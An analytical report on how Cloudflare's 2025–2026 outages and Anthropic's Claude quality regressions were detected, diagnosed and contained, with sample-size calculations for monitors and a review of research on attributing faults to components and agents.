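| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November |
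|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic (Prince also gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Two internal services bypass the newer proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger, and work on restoring an older one |
| 14:24 | They stop the distribution of new files and finish testing the older one |
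| 14:30 | A good file is in place worldwide, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Starting at 11:28, detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis 126 and the main repair 53. Cloudflare has since promised more kill switches for individual features. A perfect kill switch for Bot Management could have eliminated most of the 53-minute repair, but engineers would still have had to identify Bot Management as the component to switch off.

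Cloudflare's engineers reduced the harm before they knew the cause. They first suspected Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare services use, and spent an hour and a half treating it as the source of the trouble, trying to redirect traffic and limit accounts. At 13:05, they switched Workers KV and Access, a login service, to the older proxy. That version had the same bad file and produced useless bot scores, but internal traffic evidently did not need accurate ones. A component that gives wrong output without crashing can therefore be an acceptable fallback, provided that nothing important depends on that output.

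The errors also came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. Every five minutes the query produced a new file, which was bad if the query had run on a part of the database with the change. A good file restored the whole network until the next bad one took it down again. The failure became constant once every part of the database had the change.

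Cloudflare had followed the usual advice to introduce a change gradually, but it did not help. The rollout limited how many database machines had the change, yet each bad file still went to every server in the network. A gradual rollout contains a fault only if the effects of the change also stay within the group that has received it.

By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down. Cloudflare hosts the page entirely outside its own network so that customers can still read it during an outage. Some engineers concluded that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page, a reasonable worry after a recent series of very large attacks.

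Cloudflare's debugging tools made the outage worse. They automatically attach extra information to every unexpected error. This takes little processing power when errors are rare, but during the outage it took so much that even successful responses slowed down. Any monitor that does more work for each error has this weakness, because its workload peaks when the system has the least spare capacity. Limiting the number of detailed reports would solve the problem and lose little information, since repeated reports of the same crash add almost nothing to the first.

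Cloudflare already limits some of its monitoring in this way. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes a program that slows down large batches of health queries when the metrics database starts to become overloaded, which leaves capacity for the engineers on call. The program always lets a minimum number of queries through, so that a false warning cannot stop them altogether.

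The outage also prevented customers from changing their settings unless they were already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard. The login page used the company's own test for telling humans from bots, which had failed. After the repair, so many customers tried to log in that the dashboard became overloaded again from 14:40 to 15:30. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that in both outages its security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems depended on services that were down.

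### The kill switch of 5 December

In early December, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the content of each request in memory while checking it, and engineers were raising the limit on that content from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers, they turned it off with a kill switch, which uses a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

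Cloudflare (2025) published the code that failed. A firewall rule consists of a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second list of rules. The test tool depended on a rule with this action.

The proxy handles such a rule in two steps. It first runs the second list and creates a record of where to find the results. Later, it goes back over all the rules and, for each one with the action "execute", opens its record to fetch the results. The kill switch correctly made the proxy skip the first step, so the record did not exist. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the proxy tried to open the missing record, and the program stopped with an error.

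The bug had been in the code for many years. Engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. This time they did, following their standard procedure, and every website that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules went down. These sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves.

The newer proxy did not have the bug, because Rust makes programmers explicitly handle the possibility of a missing record. In November, the newer proxy had crashed while the older one kept running. Having two versions therefore gave Cloudflare a partial fallback in both outages, but it also doubled the code its engineers had to test. Rust's protection is incomplete, since `unwrap` let programmers handle an error by crashing.

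This time, diagnosis was quick. The change went out at 8:47 UTC, automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 8:50, and they reversed the change by 9:12. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the company, reports errors from about 8:48 to 9:10. The engineers had just made the change by hand, so it was presumably an obvious suspect, whereas the faulty file in November had come from an automatic process that ran every five minutes.

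*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a post by the engineer Lorin Hochstein, defends kill switches but argues that every reliability feature adds complexity and so creates unforeseen ways to fail. That is true in general, but this failure was easy to test for. Rules have a limited number of action types, and engineers could have switched off one rule of each type on a test server.

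The switch also did not need to act everywhere at once, because the test tool was not harming customers. If the change had first reached 1% of the servers and been rolled back automatically when the alerts arrived three minutes later, about 0.3% of traffic would have failed for three minutes, instead of 28% for 25 minutes. Operators need an instant kill switch for emergencies, but they can turn off a harmless component gradually.

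### "Fail Small"

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed a repair program called "Code Orange: Fail Small". The most important change was to treat configuration like software. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes had skipped these stages, which is how both outages spread. A new system called Snapstone now bundles configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health gets worse.

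Each team has to define in advance how to tell whether a release has succeeded, how it should progress and what should happen if it fails. Brahmbhatt and colleagues give an example of a measurement from the system that Cloudflare uses for software:

error rate = failed requests in the last 10 minutes / all requests in the last 10 minutes.

In their example, this rate should stay below 0.1%. If every request to the updated servers fails and traffic is steady, the rate passes the threshold after 0.6 seconds of failures, although collecting the data takes longer. A fault that affects one request in 2,000 produces a rate of 0.05% and never triggers a rollback.

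The false bot scores in the older proxy would not have triggered one either, because they caused no server errors. To catch false scores, the Bot Management team would need its own measurement, such as the share of requests with a score of zero. Cloudflare does not say in its completion report which measurements the team chose.

Cloudflare also changed what happens when a bad file gets through. Under its policy of failing stale where possible, the proxy should now reject an unreadable feature file and keep the old one. If there is no old file, Bot Management should fail open. Cloudflare's earlier plan had identified two places where engineers could have contained the November fault. The code that read the file could have used safe default values, and the proxy could have carried on without the failed module. The second protection is more general because it works whatever goes wrong inside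 the module.

Separating groups of customers limits the damage further. Workers, a service that runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers, now consists of several independent copies, one of which handles only free customers. Updates reach free customers first and the most critical groups last, so free customers encounter most of the faults first. The order matters because Cloudflare updated Workers more than 50 times in one week.

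Cloudflare created backup ways for staff to access 18 key services in an emergency. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 employees practiced using the new routes. The dashboard failure in November shows why this is worth rehearsing, since staff can't use an emergency control if the outage also disables the login page they need to reach it.

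Finally, Cloudflare wrote mandatory programming rules, which AI reviewers apply to new code. One rule forbids `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both outages before the code was released. This is easy to believe for November, because a program can find every `unwrap` in a file. It is less certain for December, because a reviewer would have had to notice that old code relied on a record that a kill switch could remove.

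### Later incidents

Before the program was finished, it caused an incident that became its first serious test. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send traffic for these addresses to its servers. Engineers wanted to replace the risky manual process for removing a block with a safer automatic task. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* how the new task went wrong. It was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the flag for this without a value. The server treated the empty flag as absent and returned every block, and the task began to delete them all.

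The deletions started at 17:56 UTC. An engineer stopped them at 18:46, after Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. The damage was limited because the task ran slowly. At its average rate of 22 blocks a minute, deleting all of them would have taken over three hours. Monitoring server errors would not have helped much, because requests that cannot reach Cloudflare cause no errors there. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that stops changes that are too fast or too broad. A breaker that tripped after 50 withdrawals would have stopped this task in a little over two minutes.

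Recovery took much longer than stopping the fault. About 800 blocks came back fairly easily, but around 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, which engineers had to resend to every server. The last blocks returned at 23:03, just over five hours after the start by the published timeline, although Tuber and Trumic put the total at 6 hours and 7 minutes. Cloudflare was still building a system that could quickly restore an earlier state. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers such gaps unavoidable because a known risk remains until the repair is in service.

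A fault outside Cloudflare demonstrated failing stale well. The company runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the addresses of websites. On 5 May 2026, the registry for names ending in .de began publishing invalid digital signatures. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that the security rules required 1.1.1.1 to reject the new records. But it had stored older, valid records and kept using many of them after they expired. The number of successful lookups stayed fairly steady for almost three hours. Failures rose as more records expired, though repeated attempts by the same users inflated the failure count.

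At 22:17 UTC, engineers deliberately made the service fail open by turning off signature checks for .de names. This restored the remaining lookups but left users open to forged addresses until the registry fixed its signatures. The engineers accepted the risk because the cause was public and affected everyone who checked signatures. Serving old records had given them time to make this decision. The incident supports the principle of failing stale, but not the Fail Small program itself, since serving old records follows an existing internet standard. It also showed that diagnosis can still go wrong, because a bug made 1.1.1.1 report that the registry's servers were unreachable when the actual problem was the signatures.

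There is no sign of another global outage since Cloudflare completed the program. An October 2026 copy of Cloudflare's list of outage reports has none about a Cloudflare failure after February. Smaller faults have continued. Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026) reports that the dashboard and API failed on 12 June 2026, but stored pages and security features kept working. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) records similar trouble on 20 November, which also did not affect stored pages. A dashboard outage in September 2025, before the program existed, had left stored pages unaffected too, so the program may not be the reason these later faults stayed contained.

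IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cites a tracking service that counted 76 outages in 49 Cloudflare components over 30 days. Cloudflare denied any significant disruption on the day of that report. Such a count is of little use for judging containment unless it also includes how many users each fault affected.

Seven months without a global outage is weak evidence. If such outages occurred at random, averaging two a year, the chance of none in seven months would be about 31%. At two every six years, which is closer to Cloudflare's record before the program, the chance would be about 82%. Hochstein made a similar point after the December outage, warning that two failures close together could be a coincidence.

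Cloudflare could provide much better evidence from its own records. Brahmbhatt and colleagues describe how its engineers replay data from past incidents to measure how soon the monitor would have reacted. The completion report includes no such test for the November file. It also omits how many configuration changes Snapstone has reversed and how many of those were harmless.

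## Undetected quality loss in Claude, 2025 and 2026

Crashes in one version of Cloudflare's proxy alerted engineers to a fault that was silently producing false scores in the other version. Anthropic had no such warning when its Claude models began giving some users worse answers in August 2025, or when Claude Code, its programming assistant, did the same in March 2026. Requests kept succeeding, and users complained well before the company's own tests detected a problem. Both times, the faults were in the components around the language model, which was itself sound.

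### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, the first of which sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing to let one of its models, Sonnet 4, read up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and had configured separate servers for this. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributes requests across servers sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

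The routing was also "sticky", so a server that had answered one request was likely to get the follow-ups too. Anthropic does not give the reason, but it was probably speed and cost. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, long sessions are practical only because the system reuses computation from earlier turns, so it makes sense to send the next turn to the server that did the earlier work.

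Sticky routing concentrated the bad answers among fewer users, who could have a whole bad session. With independent routing at the same 0.8% rate, a user with 500 requests would have had a 98% chance of at least one bad answer, but only four on average. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message, and the other 70% had no reason to believe the complaints.

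The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration mistake on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The history of the third fault goes back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that the most probable next token was sometimes excluded on TPUs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random from the likely ones. The top token was sometimes missing from this draw, so the engineers added a workaround. This happened because the model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. For example, the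 16-bit format rounds a probability of 0.4012 to about 0.4004. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the top token is excluded.

In August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also hidden a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

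Such bugs are common in software that runs language models. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in two popular open-source programs of this kind and attributed about 19% of them purely to numerical precision. Another error in one of these programs cut a model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and the program's developers spent months misdiagnosing it.

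### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles each prompt and runs the tools the model calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes outside the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Users could change the setting back to high, but most kept the default.

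On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce the computation needed to resume old sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of the reasons for its actions. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

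On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code sends with every request. The instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

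Anthropic could quickly rule out the models themselves because its API, which offers them to developers without the Claude Code harness, was working normally.

### Why the monitoring missed the faults

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. In its 2025 report, Anthropic concedes that the evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code, Claude may repair the line after getting an error message, and the program then passes a test that checks only the final version. Counting the repairs might have been a better measure.

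The overlap made the faults harder to diagnose, since each had different symptoms and affected a different share of traffic. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often could not see the bad answers.

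In 2026, many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude's thinking was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Anthropic considered sessions left idle for an hour a corner case, but they are normal for some heavy users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

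Anthropic had a monitor that might have caught this bug. Five weeks before the bug appeared, Willison (2026) quoted the Claude Code team as saying that it runs alerts on how often requests reuse stored computation and declares an incident if the rate falls too low. The bug reduced reuse in every affected session, but Anthropic does not say whether an alert went off. If none did, unaffected sessions may have kept the overall rate above the threshold.

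After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Evaluations of the API could not have caught the 2026 faults, because the API was unaffected. To catch them, evaluations would have had to run through the public build of Claude Code and leave a session idle for an hour.

### How many tests a monitor needs

Suppose Claude passes a test question 90% of the time on a healthy server and 60% of the time on a faulty one. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, the average pass rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points. The number of questions needed before and after the fault began is approximately

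*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| What the monitor compares | Pass rates | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| All servers, 0.8% of requests affected | 90% and 89.76% | About 248,000 |
| All servers, 16% of requests affected | 90% and 85.2% | About 740 |
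| One faulty pool and one healthy pool | 90% and 60% | About 30 |

(A common shortcut, which assumes that both groups vary equally, gives 245,000 and 610 for the first two rows.)

Testing each pool of servers separately therefore reduces the work several thousandfold in the 0.8% case. If engineers cannot send questions directly to a chosen pool, they can still record which pool answered each one. About 3,750 questions sent through the normal router would put 30 on the faulty servers. Each question would need to start a new session, because sticky routing tends to send questions from the same session to the same pool.

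More comparisons also mean more false alarms. A monitor that tests 20 pools every hour at 95% confidence will find about 24 differences a day by chance. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces this to one every two days but requires about 63 questions per pool instead of 30.

The test questions also have to resemble the requests that fail. The misrouted requests went to servers configured for very long inputs, which might have passed a test made of long inputs. To find the fault, engineers would have had to test them with short questions, which those servers were never supposed to receive. Counting the short requests that reached those servers would have been better still, because the correct number was zero and no statistics would have been needed. Separate pools help less with the compiler bug, because a faulty server still answered many requests correctly.

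Cheaper tests look for any change in a model's output, good or bad. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a model the letter "x", record the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, and check whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. Running this test hourly costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test that uses 100 algebra questions, and it distinguished altered models from the originals at least as well. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on one large gateway return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid needing them by using prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely, so that a small change in the model shows up in the text it returns.

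An operator could run either test on every server pool at almost no cost. A positive result would show only that something had changed, so engineers would still need quality tests to decide whether to take the pool out of service. Neither test would have detected the 2026 faults if it had been run against the API.

### User reports as a monitoring signal

Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, when the routing fault affected less than 1% of requests. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. The delay is partly understandable because such complaints are unreliable on their own. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that they are often unfounded. One possible reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), is that people notice more flaws once a tool stops feeling magical. Techzine's *Debate over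 Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that users in 2026 also cited falling benchmark scores as proof of a decline, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tests.

The best evidence from a user came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*). She found that Claude had begun to read less code before editing it and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. His objection to her measure of reasoning depth is fair, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports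 that Laurenzo dated the shift from late February into early March, so it may have begun before the first of the three changes in Anthropic's account.

Outsiders who regularly test Claude face the same sample-size problem as Anthropic. The maker of a public tracker that gave Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. At API prices, the runs would have cost $100 to $150 a day. Suppose Claude Code completes 60% of such tasks and a fault reduces this to 57%. Detecting the drop takes about 4,200 runs in each group, or 12 weeks per group at 50 runs a day, but the length instruction was in place for only four days. A co-author of the benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times each day. Five repetitions would reach 4,200 runs in three days, at a cost of $3,000 to $4,500 a day. That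 is a lot for a volunteer but very little for Anthropic.

Complaints are more useful if the company knows which component produced each answer. Suppose users click "thumbs down" on one answer in 1,000, and a fault doubles that rate for the 0.8% of answers it affects. By the same formula, the company would need about 246 million answers in each group to detect the change in the overall rate. If it sorted the clicks by server pool, it would need only about 23,500 answers from the faulty pool and the same number from a healthy one. Anthropic received complaints in 2025 but says it lacked a clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

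Unlike an automatic score, a report that includes the user's conversation also makes it easier for engineers to read that conversation and try to reproduce the problem. In both episodes, Anthropic credited such detailed reports with helping it isolate the faults.

### Removing each fault

| Fault | Time until removal | What engineers did | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests (2025) | 30 days until the fix, 42 until it was in place across Anthropic's own platform | Corrected the routing | Worse answers, but only for some users |
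| Corrupted output (2025) | 8 days | Rolled back the configuration | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
| Compiler bug (2025) | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Rolled back the new code, then switched to an exact method | No distinctive symptom on record |
| Lower reasoning effort (2026) | 34 days | Restored the old default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Discarded reasoning (2026) | 15 days | Corrected the code in a new version | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out |
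| Length instruction (2026) | 4 days | Removed the instruction | No distinctive symptom on record |

Most of these faults lasted much longer than 4.2 days, the average time to detect a silent failure in Paul and Nandy's collection. The fault that corrupted output had the most recognizable symptom, and engineers removed it faster than any other fault of 2025. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that Thai characters in an English answer are easier to investigate than a general impression that the model has become less intelligent. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new code.

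A rollback is quick because engineers only need to know which change caused the problem. While still investigating the compiler bug, they rolled back the code that exposed it on Haiku 3.5. They later did the same on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they had never reproduced the problem there. Engineers had to correct the routing fault, but in the meantime reversing the load-balancing change of 29 August might have cut the affected share from as much as 16% back to around 0.8%. Anthropic doesn't say whether they tried this.

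A rollback can also cover too few models. Willison's post quotes Anthropic's notice that a software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that engineers had reversed it for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted output. The same fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, so checking every model that had received the rollout could have ended the fault there five days earlier.

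The length instruction is the clearest case of switching off one small part. Engineers removed it and left the model and the rest of the harness in place. The evidence against the instruction was modest, since only one evaluation in a broader set showed the drop, and if engineers test many lines against many evaluations, some will appear harmful by chance. The drop did appear in two models, which makes chance less likely. Engineers did not need strong proof to remove the instruction, because the only downside was some extra text and the change was easy to reverse.

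InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found instructions about brevity still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed one. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the instruction Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

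### Slow disclosure

Anthropic described two of the bugs in an incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September. Its full report followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. A developer objected in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that many users had known for weeks. The complaints were angrier in 2026, when the full report came seven weeks after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" and the security executive Dave Kennedy, who welcomed the report but called a month's wait "crummy".

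Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and that neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The sample-size calculation makes this believable for the routing fault, and the hidden caching bug was difficult to find. The explanation is weaker for the lower effort setting, because Anthropic chose that change, announced it in the product and knew from its own tests that it slightly reduced intelligence. Users began complaining soon afterwards, and the company took 34 days to reverse it.

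Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this and said it never intentionally degrades its models. No evidence in either episode contradicts that statement about the models. But Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed and lower token use when it lowered the default effort, and users found the product worse.

The critics' best argument concerns what Anthropic said while it was investigating. It began looking into the reports in early March and fixed the caching bug on 10 April. In the Axios article, published six days after the fix, the company responded to the complaints by pointing to a 6 March post about how to change the effort setting. Anthropic may have wanted to finish its diagnosis before publishing it, but it could have announced in March that it was investigating without naming a cause. This might have brought in more of the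 detailed reports that eventually helped it find the faults.

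## Experiments on finding the component at fault

Disengaging a component only helps if that component is at fault, and the one that shows the symptom is often downstream of the one that caused it. Finding the cause can also be slow. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to find the component that had failed, and Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the cause of some of their faults.

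When its index is damaged, for example, the support assistant's retriever returns passages from the wrong policy, and the language model refuses a refund for a cracked kettle. A backup model would read the same passages and refuse too, even though complaints about the reply make the language model seem to be at fault. Paul and Nandy report that retrieval failures multiplied errors in generated text by 2.3 in their 150 incidents, but they don't explain how they calculated this.

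For a retriever and a language model, two quality scores are enough to find the fault. If the passages don't fit the question but the reply follows from them, the retriever is at fault. If the passages fit but the reply contradicts them, the language model is at fault. Faults are harder to find in longer chains because errors can begin in more places and engineers rarely know what each step should have produced.

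### Altering the input and comparing the outputs

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a five-step method that does not require known correct answers. It uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output may change when the input changes. For example, adding fog to a photograph should not cause the system to detect new objects in it.

1. Run the system on an input and record what each component receives and returns.
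2. Alter the input slightly and run the system again.
3. Compare each component's two outputs. A component that breaks one of its relations gets a mark, and so does one that ran in only one of the two runs.
4. Count the test as a failure if any component broke a relation.
5. Repeat this for many inputs. For each component *i*, divide its marks by the number of failed tests to get its failure contribution, FC*ᵢ*.

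The component's share of the blame is then

α*ᵢ* = FC*ᵢ* / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FC*ₙ*).

This formula can assign the largest share of blame to the wrong component. Suppose the shop rewords 100 customer questions without changing their meaning. In ten tests, the retriever returns different passages, and the language model therefore offers a different refund. In two more, the language model changes the refund although the passages are the same. The retriever's output changed in 10 of the 12 failed tests and the language model's in all 12, so the retriever gets 45% of the blame and the language model 55%, although the language model caused only two of the failures. Engineers could correct this by giving the language model the reworded question with the original passages, which would leave only its own two errors.

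Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. They tried the method on three systems, the main one being a railway inspection system. It has an object detector, which finds things such as signals and speed signs, and five classifiers, which read the details of certain objects. They altered the images with 15 effects, such as fog, snow and noise, at five strengths. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The table gives some of the published blame scores, with their sums added.

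| Effect | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The detector has the highest score for every effect. However, the scores do not add up to 1, as shares of the blame should, so they cannot be the quantity that the formula defines. They may be the fraction of tests in which each component broke a relation.

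The detector's four relations also do not penalize missed objects. They require that no new objects appear, that the remaining boxes overlap the original ones by more than 0.9, that their labels stay the same, and that no additional classifiers run. A detector that found nothing would satisfy all four, even though the train relies on it to find signals. That may be why impulse noise, which covers the image with speckles, gave the detector its best score.

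The second system was an ensemble of three image classifiers. The method estimated their accuracy to within two percentage points of the true values. It picked the custom-built network as the worst of the three, but VGG16 was slightly less accurate (79.84% against 80.00%). The third system reads text in photographs, and its published results give a score for each image instead of each component. None of the three experiments tested whether the method could find a fault planted in one component.

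A component that is always wrong in the same way would also go undetected. If the retriever returns last year's refund policy however the customer words the question, it satisfies every consistency relation.

### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers look for the fault in the log of a failed task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Software generated 126 of these systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One.

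For each log, three experts named the agent and the step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark. At step 12, a web-browsing agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings. At step 16, another agent compared two top-ten lists and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and the count of shared films at step 19 was five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16. Replacing the browsing agent would not have prevented the failure, because its table was correct.

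The experts needed 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own verdicts. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, do the same work in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent at fault (53.5% correct, against about 21% for random guessing). Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step (14.2%, against about 12%). In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

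*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a much simpler method than using GPT-4o, a score based on error messages, retries, repeated text and drift away from the task. On Magentic-One's logs, it identified the right agent 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, and found the right step as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was clearly better on the other logs.

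Some newer methods organize the log to help a language model find the fault. Deng and colleagues link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards along these links. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through the hand-overs between agents, so that the model reads fewer steps in full. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model. It trains a simple statistical model on labelled failures to rank steps by their words and character sequences, and ranking takes about 9 milliseconds per log.

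| Method | Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 300 logs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 logs with planted errors | 85.1% | 90.9% |
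| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures | not reported | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, with two smaller models | 1,140 logs, 156 steps on average | 52% | 22–24% |

(Zhang and colleagues give the two kinds of system equal weight. The 2026 papers count every log once, except for Duan and colleagues' 85.1%, which gives each multi-agent framework equal weight. Counting every log once would change the 2025 figures by less than three points.)

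Engineers need to know which step went wrong to repair an agent, but they can switch it off knowing only that it is at fault. The most relevant accuracy figure for natural failures is therefore about 70%. Accuracy would probably be lower in a system in service, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which a live monitor would not have. They withheld the answers for the 1,140 long logs, where accuracy was much lower, though the length of these logs must also have contributed.

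Planted errors are far easier to find than natural ones. Duan and colleagues' method still found 86.8% of planted errors after they removed the task and masked the words that carry the content. This suggests that planted errors have a recognizable form, which ordinary mistakes may lack. The method also adapts poorly to unfamiliar software. On agent frameworks left out of its training, it found the right step 49.0% of the time overall, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%.

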